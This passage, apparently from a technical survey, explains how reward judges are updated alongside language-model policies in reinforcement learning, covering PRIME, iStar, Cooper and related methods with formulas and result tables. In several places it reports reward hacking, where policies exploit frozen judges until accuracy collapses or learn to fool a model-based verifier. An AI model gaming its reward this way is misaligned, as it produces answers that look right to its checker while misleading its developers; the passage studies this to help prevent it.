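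Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out more exactly what a changing reward can break. Their agents earn a small bonus for reaching promising situations. A function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, rates each state $s$, and moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below one. If the potential stays fixed and bounded, the bonuses cancel in pairs:

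$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. If the potential changes from $\Phi_t$ to $\Phi_{t+1}$ between two steps, the pair leaves a remainder:

$$\gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi_t(s_{t+1})-\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big].$$

This remainder depends on which states the agents visit, so it can favour a worse policy. The agents also learn from a replay buffer of up to 5,000 past episodes, whose rewards still contain bonuses from old potentials.

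In one task, three agents each had to cover a different landmark. They succeeded 74.4% of the time without a bonus, but only 15.2% of the time when a language model chose new weights for the potential every episode. Keeping the weights fixed within each phase of training gave 84.1%. Moving them a fifth of the way towards each new setting gave 86.7%.

The weights changed only between episodes, so the bonuses within each new episode still cancelled. The outdated rewards in the buffer are therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than a failure of the bonuses to cancel, although Keddouri and colleagues did not vary the buffer's size to check. Constant change did not always hurt, and a changing reward can be far better than one that gives the learner almost no signal. In a foraging task, a bonus that could change every episode raised the agents' success rate from 0.1% unaided to 95.0%.

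How far these cases apply to language models depends on whether the training algorithm uses information from past rewards. Suppose a judge update adds 2 to every score, which the Bradley–Terry formula allows. A critic still predicts the old average, so every answer scores higher than expected, and training reinforces good and bad answers alike until the critic learns the new average. An algorithm that subtracts the mean score of a group of answers is unaffected, as long as the same version of the judge scored the whole group. It also uses no outdated rewards unless developers reuse answers with scores from an earlier judge.

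Li's program also changed the agent's goal, whereas a good judge update brings the reward closer to a goal that stays the same. For joint training, the two cases are mainly a reason to rescore stored answers and retrain any critic after each judge update, and are weaker evidence for never updating the judge.

### A decision procedure

A pilot run with a frozen judge shows how quickly the judge's accuracy falls. At the start and about every hundred steps, the developer measures that accuracy on current samples against trusted labels. With 400 pairs of answers and an accuracy near 75%, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a fall of three points may be chance. With 1,200 pairs per measurement, a fall of five points is unlikely to be chance.

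If the judge is already inaccurate at the start of training, drift is not yet the problem. The easiest remedy to try is fitting the judge once to the starting policy's answers. If that doesn't raise its accuracy, the developer probably needs a more capable judge before planning an update schedule.

The next step is to compare the fall in the judge's accuracy with the length of the planned run. Suppose accuracy is 78% at the start, 75% after 200 steps and 72% after 400. At that rate it will reach 66% after 800 steps and 60% after 1,200. If 66% is the lowest acceptable figure, the judge can stay frozen for a 600-step run, but a 1,200-step run needs at least one refit before step 800. The right minimum depends on the task, so the pilot should also track outside quality, and the minimum should be higher than the judge's accuracy when that quality stopped improving. This linear projection is only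 a planning estimate. Some of the policies in Liu and colleagues' study changed course after 700 steps or more, so the measurements have to continue through the main run.

Finally, the developer has to check that outside labels exist and are still reliable on the policy's current answers. This means testing the label source on answers from late in the pilot, when a source like gpt-oss-120b may start to approve exploits, and having people read a sample. If the labels are reliable, refitting the judge in rounds is a sensible default because it leaves time to inspect each new judge before the policy trains against it. Updating at every step makes more sense when labels are automatic and the training algorithm keeps no old rewards. If nobody can supply reliable labels, an update may only reinforce the judge's mistakes, so it is safer to freeze the judge, keep the run short, and have people read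 the answers before extending it.

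## Updating a process reward model from checked answers

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests suit frequent judge updates, because a program can label each answer as soon as the policy writes it. But the label covers only the whole answer, and a process reward model has to score its parts. With *implicit process rewards*, the judge trains on whole answers, and its formula then yields a score for every token. PRIME, a training method built on this idea, updates the judge at every step of policy training.

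### Token scores from whole-answer labels

Labelling the steps directly takes a lot of computation. One common approach stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times and counts how often the final answer is right. With ten steps and eight continuations of each, that takes 80 extra solutions per problem. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on whole answers. Joint training would require this labelling for every batch.

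Their alternative changes how the judge produces a score. The judge is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and its reward for an answer $y$ compares the probability it gives that answer with the probability from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

An answer earns a positive reward if the judge gives it a higher probability than the reference does. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward and is separate from the strength of the policy's KL penalty.

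A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})} = \sum_t \underbrace{\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}}_{r_\phi(y_t)}$$

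The token rewards therefore add up to the answer's reward exactly, whatever the judge's weights are. Here is a three-token answer with $\beta = 0.05$:

| Token | Judge's probability | Reference's probability | Ratio | Token reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | +0.0347 | 0.0347 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.0347 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.0203 | 0.0203 |

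The judge gives the whole answer a probability of 0.108 and the reference gives it 0.072. The ratio is 1.5, and $0.05 \times \ln 1.5$ is 0.0203, the same as the running total.

Training converts the reward into a predicted chance that the answer is correct, $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, and compares it with the checker's label $\ell$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is the cross-entropy:

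$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\ell\log\sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1-\ell)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big]$$

In the example, the predicted chance is 50.5%. Small differences in token probability add up over longer answers, so the prediction can move much further from 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, the predicted chance reaches 90% if the judge makes each token about 4.5% more probable than the reference does.

If the checker marks the three-token answer correct, the loss pushes all three token rewards up equally, including the negative one. The judge can learn to favour one token over another only by training on many answers, for instance if a particular wrong substitution appears mostly in failed solutions.

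Yuan and colleagues also prove a result about the running total, $q_t$. Take the average of $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer after token $t$. Since $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is just the ratio of the two models' probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_{\text{endings}}\pi_\phi(\text{ending}\mid y_{\le t}) = e^{q_t/\beta}.$$

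The sum equals one because the judge's probabilities for all possible endings add up to one. The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward, weighted towards the best endings. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to finish with a reward of 1 or −1, the ordinary average is 0, but with $\beta = 0.05$ the running total is 0.97. The rewards in this average are the judge's own, so the result also holds for a judge that scores answers wrongly.

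### How PRIME updates both models

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) began by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, on 230,000 worked solutions. Copies of the fine-tuned model served as the policy, the judge and the reference. The judge and reference were identical at first, so every token reward started at zero.

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
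2. A rule-based checker marks them. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a program gets the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter keeps the prompts on which the policy's accuracy falls within a middle range. This discards prompts that are too easy or too hard, and it balances right and wrong answers in the judge's training data.
4. The judge and the reference model compute a reward for every token in the remaining answers.
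5. The judge trains on those answers with the cross-entropy loss.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards from step 4 with the checker's marks into an *advantage* for each token, which sets how strongly the optimiser reinforces it.
7. The optimiser updates the policy, with a limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move.

With $K$ answers to a prompt, the advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

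$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y^i_s) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_o(y^j).$$

Here $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the mean token reward of another answer, $r_o$ is the checker's mark, and $\gamma$ is a discount, which is 1 in PRIME. Both halves use the average over the other answers as their baseline, a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Cui and colleagues compute the halves separately because adding the raw rewards can make training numerically unstable.

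Suppose the three-token answer and one of the other three answers are correct, and the token rewards of those other three average zero. The checker's half is then $1 - \tfrac13 = 0.667$ for every token. The judge's half is the sum of the token rewards from each token to the end, which gives 0.020, −0.014 and 0.020. Adding the two halves gives advantages of 0.687, 0.652 and 0.687, so the optimiser reinforces the second token only slightly less than the other two. In an answer of a thousand tokens, the judge's half could become about as large as the checker's.

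The last step limits the update by *clipping*. The optimiser multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, but ignores gains from moving that ratio outside a set range. If the range is 20%, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable. Clipping helps limit the step size, which determined whether the loop settled or oscillated in the two-answer model.

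The judge's learning rate was $10^{-6}$, twice the policy's $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and both models used batches of 256. Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and used no KL penalty. The training set held 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems.

### Results after 240 steps

For comparison, Cui and colleagues trained the same starting model with the checker's marks alone.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checker only | PRIME |
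|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average as published | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

The published averages put PRIME 4.1 points ahead. But the seven checker-only scores average 38.1, not the published 36.9, so either that average or one of the scores is a misprint. If the scores are right, PRIME leads by 2.9 points.

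PRIME reached the checker-only run's final training reward in 40% as many steps. Its test average rose less steadily, from 36.8 after 80 steps to 36.5 after 160, 41.0 after 240 and 43.9 after 592, so a comparison at a single checkpoint is unreliable. Better evidence that the judge helps is that adding it also improved results with three other policy-training algorithms, by 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE and 3.6 with PPO.

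Gains from training can depend on the starting model, so PRIME's rise from 28.8 to 41.0 doesn't measure how good its rewards were. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. PRIME's lead over the checker-only run is more informative, since both runs began with the same model.

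### What the judge's updates contributed

Cui and colleagues also pretrained a judge on about 500,000 extra answers generated by Llama and Qwen models. They then ran PRIME with this judge frozen and with it updated online. To measure each judge's accuracy, they paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right one got the higher reward. The frozen judge started out accurate but gradually got worse as the policy changed. The updated judge became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better in training and testing.

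A judge that started as a plain copy of the policy did better than either, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at first. Cui and colleagues suggest that it benefited from training only on the policy's own answers. In Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison of frozen judges, training on the policy's own answers also worked better. For a loop like PRIME, a separate pretraining stage for the judge may be wasted effort.

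If the plain copy were frozen, it would give every token a reward of zero throughout training, which is the same as training with the checker alone. The comparison after 240 steps therefore already measures what that judge learned during the run, so a separate experiment with a frozen copy is unnecessary.

By default, PRIME scores each batch before the judge trains on it, so the policy's rewards come from a judge that is one update behind. Scoring the batch again after the update raised the judge's accuracy, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. Some of the accuracy gain may be memorization, because the judge had just trained on the labels of the answers it was scoring.

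The reference model can be either the starting model or the latest policy. Cui and colleagues found similar training rewards with both. Using the latest policy avoids running a third model, unless training also includes a KL penalty towards the starting model, which requires keeping that model. In a related loop with much smaller models, Gao and colleagues got higher average accuracy with the latest policy, at 16.7% against 15.2% on a Qwen model and 4.8% against 3.8% on a Llama model. They argue that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, a few tokens come to dominate the judge's updates, which makes the updates noisy.

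Cui and colleagues also tried training base models directly, without the fine-tuning stage. The 7-billion-parameter model overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version within 32 steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so within 16. But the gains levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the policy's answers had become less varied. Less variety means fewer prompts with both right and wrong answers to learn from.

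### Whether the judge would be stable without the checker

PRIME fits the definition of tracking because the judge becomes more accurate on current samples while the policy improves on outside tests. But the checker supplies the judge's labels, and its marks also enter the policy's advantage directly. If the judge began to reward nonsense, the next batch of labels would correct it, and in the meantime the checker's half of the advantage would push the policy away from the nonsense. An error in the checker, however, would affect the policy both directly and through the judge.

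The PRIME experiments always used checked answers both to update the process judge and to reward the policy directly. They support the claim that a process judge can stay accurate when every batch has correct labels, but they do not show that the judge could guide a policy alone.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three ready-made process reward models and no answer labels. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps. Two started at about 52.8% accuracy and fell to 2.2% and 0.0%. The third rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then also fell to zero. None of the judges was updated during training, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can exploit a process judge, but not whether updating the judge would have prevented the collapse.

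*ScalePRM* (2025) reports the opposite outcome for a judge that writes out its checks of each step. Its developers trained it without ground-truth answers, using extra computation for verification. Policies rewarded by this judge averaged 41.13% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% for policies rewarded by a checker. Random rewards left accuracy flat at 29.67%, so the starting model does not improve with just any reward. A good enough process judge can therefore replace the checker for a whole training run, although this judge, too, had finished its training before the policy's began.

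Two further runs of PRIME would separate the checker's two roles, training the judge and rewarding the policy directly. The first run would still train the judge on the checker's labels but remove the checker's marks from the policy's advantage. The second would keep those marks and train the judge on labels from another source. If the policy collapsed only in the first run, that would mean the direct reward had kept it stable.

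### Coarser scores for agents

An agent that shops on a website or solves a puzzle acts over many turns, and each turn can contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted implicit rewards to this setting in a method called iStar. It gives one reward to each step, meaning the reasoning and the action together:

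$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the step, $h_t$ is the task together with everything the agent has observed so far, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the previous version of the policy. The judge is trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the summed step rewards. Training therefore requires only a ranking of attempts, whereas PRIME's loss is designed for right-or-wrong labels. The policy's advantage is again the sum of an outcome term for the attempt and a term for the step. Dividing each term by its standard deviation keeps a change in the judge's scale from affecting the balance between them.

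On WebShop, a simulated online store, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 77.4% of the time when trained with outcome rewards alone, 81.5% with PRIME and 86.5% with iStar, averaged over three runs. PRIME kept pace with iStar early on but then stagnated and fluctuated sharply. The averages understate this instability because Liu, Wang and colleagues reported the best validation result from each run.

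They blame PRIME's token-level rewards, which add noise over long attempts. PRIME also differs from iStar in its loss, so they tested reward granularity within iStar, running each variant once.

| Variant | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Judge's rewards per token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Judge's rewards per step, added to the outcome reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
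| Judge's rewards per step, kept separate | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Scoring whole steps beat scoring tokens on both WebShop and VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, but only when the step and outcome advantages stayed separate. The margin on WebShop is about 7 points, which is more than the usual variation between runs, but a single run of each variant isn't enough to confirm the difference.

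Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested their method on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which no program can check success. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%. The smaller gain is within the variation between runs. GPT-4o graded the conversations, so these gains also lack the independent check available in the shopping and puzzle tasks.

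Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, studied the noise by training an assistant to tutor simulated students and tracking the judge's scores for the same text during training. The ranking of whole turns soon settled, but the token scores took much longer, and high rewards kept moving between unremarkable words such as "with" and "please". The researchers compared each ranking with the judge's own average over the last 70 steps, so the comparison measures how soon the scores stopped changing, not whether they were right.

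Even for a fixed set of conversations, the relation between the judge's total and the actual outcome kept shifting in scale. Their remedy lets the judge divide up the outcome reward but not change its size. If $R_k$ is the judge's total for turn $k$ and $R$ is the outcome of the conversation, the turn's reward becomes

$$\tilde R_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}\,R ,$$

where $\eta$ controls how evenly the turns share the reward. Suppose the outcome is 0.8, the judge's totals for three turns are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The turns then receive 0.47, 0.21 and 0.12. If the judge's scale doubles, the split becomes more lopsided, at 0.63, 0.13 and 0.04, but the sum is still 0.8. A failed conversation with an outcome of zero earns nothing on any turn, however highly the judge rates it. This protects the policy from an unreliable judge more firmly than PRIME does, where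 a large process reward can outweigh the checker's mark.

### The mismatch between answers and prefixes

Averaging over a turn reduces noise, but Gao and colleagues argue that the token scores have a more basic problem, which is that the judge's training constrains only their total over a complete answer, while policy training uses the partial totals. In the three-token example, rewards of 0.0347, −0.0347 and 0.0203 produce the same loss as rewards of −1, +1 and 0.0203, because both sets sum to 0.0203. The judge could therefore rate the first token as slightly good or very bad, and the answer's label would give no way to tell which rating is right.

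Yuan and colleagues' result about the running total does not remove this freedom. It relates the total after each token to the judge's rewards for every possible ending, but the judge has trained on only the few endings that the policy wrote. Errors in its rewards for the other endings carry over into these totals.

Gao and colleagues' repair is to train on every prefix, meaning every partial answer from the first token onwards. They first divide the running total by the number of tokens, so that long prefixes don't get extreme scores merely for being long:

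$$\bar v_\phi(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

Each prefix then takes the label of the finished answer, and the loss averages over all $T$ prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ell\log\sigma(\bar v_\phi(t)-m) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_\phi(t)+m)\big)\Big]$$

The margin $m$ pushes the scores of successful and failed attempts further apart. With Gao and colleagues' settings, $\beta = 10$ and $m = 5$, the prefixes in the three-token example score 6.9, 0 and 1.4. If the answer is correct, their losses are 0.14, 5.0 and 3.7. Training now concentrates on the second and third prefixes, which the judge rates too low, instead of pushing every token equally.

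The process reward model is trained to predict whether the policy will succeed from a given prefix, and one finished attempt is a fair but very rough sample of that. The labels are noisy because a prefix that contains a mistake still gets a label of 1 if the policy later recovers.

The repair helped most with finding the first wrong step in a solution, as expected from the criticism. On ProcessBench, which tests this ability, the average score rose from 25.4 to 39.1 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and by between 3.4 and 8.3 points with three other judges. Choosing the best of several complete answers improved much less, by 3.0 points with the small Qwen judge and by less than half a point with the others. The solutions in ProcessBench also have a different format from the judges' training data, so part of the gain there may come from better handling of unfamiliar text.

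Even the repaired judge's scores are a poor guide to the value of any single token. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partly finished solutions and let the policy complete each one. The change in the judge's score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the answer was right. The score for the whole prefix was more useful and would rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 64% of the time. Developers who inspect these judges during a run should therefore interpret scores for prefixes or whole steps rather than individual tokens.

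### A judge that fails with correct labels

Gao and colleagues also found that a judge can get worse even when it is trained on correct labels for fresh answers. When they updated their judge online in the most direct way, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the judge's accuracy quickly fell towards chance. The policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen judge.

They attribute the collapse to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. The checker passed fewer than 8% of this policy's answers during training. The loop kept only prompts with both right and wrong answers, but with four answers per prompt and such a weak policy, most of those prompts would have had one right answer and three wrong ones. A judge can lower its loss on such data by giving every answer a low score, without learning what makes an answer right.

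One of their two corrections reweights the answers. If a share $\mu$ of the answers to a prompt are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $1-\mu$ and each wrong one gets $\mu$. With one right answer in four, the right answer has a weight of 0.75 and the three wrong ones have 0.25 each, so right and wrong answers have the same total weight. The other correction adds $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ to the judge's score inside the loss. For the same prompt this is −1.1, so a score of zero corresponds to a 25% predicted chance of success. The score then only has to reflect how the answers differ, since the added term accounts for how hard the prompt is.

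Either correction alone stabilised training, and the two together worked best. With the small Qwen policy, using both raised final accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%. PRIME's prompt filter serves a similar purpose, but Gao and colleagues' result suggests that filtering may not be enough if the policy is weak.

The choice of negative examples matters in other schemes too. *rePIRL* (2026) trains a process judge to prefer expert solutions to the policy's own. As the policy improves, the judge may learn to reject good answers because the policy wrote them. The method avoids this by moving corrected answers to the expert side and keeping only failed ones as the policy's examples, which made the learned reward more reliable. It also weights samples differently when updating the judge, to account for changes in the policy. This weighting consistently beat the simpler approach of making more policy updates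 in each round.

### PRIME on other models

Gao and colleagues reran PRIME on four starting models, again with a rule-based checker. The figures are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Checker only | PRIME | Checker and repaired judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 28.7% | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
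| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME beat the checker alone by less than a point on the Qwen models and did slightly worse on the Llama models. The comparison is not exact, because the checker-only runs used GRPO while PRIME normally uses RLOO. Gao and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, also do not report how much results varied between runs. Still, the gains are much smaller than those in Cui and colleagues' original paper, and they appear only in the model family used there.

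Training with the repaired judge did better than training with the checker alone in all four cases, by 1.8 and 2.8 points on the Qwen models but only 0.5 and 0.1 on the Llama models. Gao and colleagues gained up to 1.4 more points by also applying the judge's scores to likely tokens that the policy had not chosen. It therefore makes sense for a developer with a reliable checker to train with the checker alone first. A jointly trained process judge has to improve on that result by enough to justify a second model in training, and it may not do so on models outside the Qwen family.

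## Updating a judge from an incomplete checker

PRIME depends on a checker that is reliable both when it accepts an answer and when it rejects one. Many rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones written in a form the rules don't cover. Developers can still train a judge from such a checker if they treat its acceptances and rejections differently.

### What a rule confirms and what it misses

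*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct. Math-Verify is a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer.

| | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong solutions | 15 | 534 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 345 of 360 (95.8%), so accepted solutions are good positive examples for training a judge. *Recall* is the share of correct solutions that the program accepts, here 345 of 549 (62.8%). The program rejected the other 204 correct solutions, which make up 27.6% of its 738 rejections, so rejected solutions are poor negative examples.

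The shares of accepted and rejected solutions that are correct both depend on how often the policy is right. Suppose Math-Verify accepts 62.8% of correct solutions and 2.7% of wrong ones, however good the policy is. If the policy solves 10% of its problems, 72% of accepted solutions and 4% of rejected ones are correct. If it solves 80%, 99% of accepted solutions and 60% of rejected ones are correct. As the policy improves, accepted solutions become more reliable positive examples, but most rejected solutions end up mislabelled as wrong.

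Recall can also fall as policies get stronger. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that three common rule-based checkers had precision above 99% but average recall of 86%. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match by rule. On general science questions, one checker's recall was 47%.

Better settings may let the checker accept some of the correct answers it now rejects, before anyone trains a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. One configuration accepted 53.8% of a set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals, and another accepted 95.2% of the same set.

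### How Cooper trains the judge

Cooper's judge is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,738 solutions from 11 other models, keeping only those on which Math-Verify and a language model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same verdict. Joint training then repeats four steps.

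1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The judge scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy by comparing scores within the group, with a small KL penalty.
2. The loop picks at random one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example, $y^+$.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer at a similar length. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example, $y^-$.
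4. The judge $r_\phi$ trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, where $a$ is the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,a,y^+)-r_\phi(x,a,y^-)\big)$$

Math-Verify never rewards the policy directly, so a correct answer in an unusual form can still earn a high score. This is the main difference from PRIME, which also uses the checker's mark to compute the policy's advantage.

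Making negatives by rewriting confirmed solutions to be wrong avoids most of the mislabelling. Math-Verify's rejection is weak evidence by itself that a solution is wrong, but here the assistant has also tried to make it wrong. If the assistant fails in one attempt out of ten, only about 4% of the negatives will actually be correct solutions. The calculation is the same as for a policy that gets 90% of its problems wrong.

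The method has three weaknesses. First, the negatives are not sampled from the current policy, so if the policy finds an exploit, the judge's training data never includes it marked as wrong. Second, the policy writes all the positives and the assistant writes all the negatives, so the judge could learn to recognise the writer instead of detecting errors. Hong and colleagues used the policy's starting model as the assistant, which reduces the difference between the writers at first, but the policy's style can change during training. Third, the loop skips the judge update for any problem on which Math-Verify accepts no solution. If an exploit replaced every genuine solution to a problem, the judge would stop receiving data on that problem.

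### The frozen judge's collapse and the updated judge's gain

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 mathematics problems. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
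| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91% for the Qwen policy with the frozen judge, both in the paper and on the project's web page, but the five scores average 29.17%. The policy therefore lost about 25 points from its starting level, not the 16 the paper reports.

The collapse began around step 120. The average reward from the frozen judge jumped to nearly 1, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. The decline probably continued, since the results table gives a MATH500 accuracy of 29.7%. This is a clear case of overoptimisation. The Llama policy also ended far below its starting point.

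With the updated judge, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The reward level is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because a judge trained on pairs can lower all its scores without getting better at recognising exploits.

Updating the judge prevented the collapse, but it improved on training with Math-Verify alone by only 0.54 and 0.50 points. When Hong and colleagues rounded the updated judge's scores to 0 or 1, the gain on the Qwen policy shrank to 0.38. They do not report how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small could be chance. A developer who already has a rule-based checker and reference answers gets nearly all the benefit without a second model.

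A recall of 63% can overstate how much room a checker leaves for improvement, because the figure comes from solutions by many different models, and a policy rewarded by the checker can learn to write in the form it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Once a policy has done so, the checker misses fewer of its correct answers, which leaves fewer for the judge to recover.

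Huang and colleagues got a larger gain with a simpler method. Their hybrid checker applies the rule first, then uses a frozen language model to check only the answers that the rule rejects. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy rose from 55.0% with the rule alone to 57.3% with the hybrid, and training took about a quarter longer. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rule missed more correct answers. Cooper has not been compared with this hybrid, and the two studies used different policies and data, so it has yet to be shown that training the policy and judge together works better.

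The hybrid can also be exploited, because a nonsense answer fails the rule-based check and then goes to the model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to verify answers, its precision and recall on a fixed test set both improved, but the policy learned to fool it. The best checkpoint from that run scored only 55.6%.

### What steady accuracy leaves untested

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the updates made the judge worse at marking ordinary solutions, and found that they did not. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled solutions, stayed near 89.7% throughout training, fluctuating by less than half a percentage point.

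The benchmark scores do not show that the judge stayed accurate on the policy's latest answers, because the benchmark can't distinguish the judge that worked from the frozen judge, which failed. The frozen judge scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and its score would have stayed the same while the policy collapsed because its weights never changed.

A better test would take solutions from both policies every 20 steps or so, have people label them, and measure both judges on all of them. If updating had closed the exploit, the updated judge would give low scores to late samples from the policy trained against the frozen judge. If it also scored those samples highly, the policy in the joint run had not found the exploit, perhaps because the reward kept changing. Hong and colleagues don't describe the exploiting answers, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

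### Agents whose checker marks only the outcome

A checker for an agent may also be incomplete because it tests only the final result. A script can test whether a file ended up in the right folder, but it can't identify which of thirty clicks helped. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to fill in the missing step scores and updates the judge together with the policy.

The judge reads each step, reasons about it in text and votes +1 or −1. It does this three times per step. If $O$ is the attempt's outcome, +1 for success or −1 for failure, and $S_j$ is the judge's $j$-th vote out of $m$, the step's reward is

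$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j ,$$

with $\lambda = 1$ by default. The policy trains on this reward, compared across attempts at the same step number. Each of the judge's evaluations earns $R \cdot S_j$. Suppose the votes on a step are +1, +1 and −1. In a successful attempt $R$ is 1.33, so the two positive votes earn 1.33 each and the negative vote earns −1.33. In a failed attempt $R$ is −0.67, and the negative vote is now the one with the positive reward.

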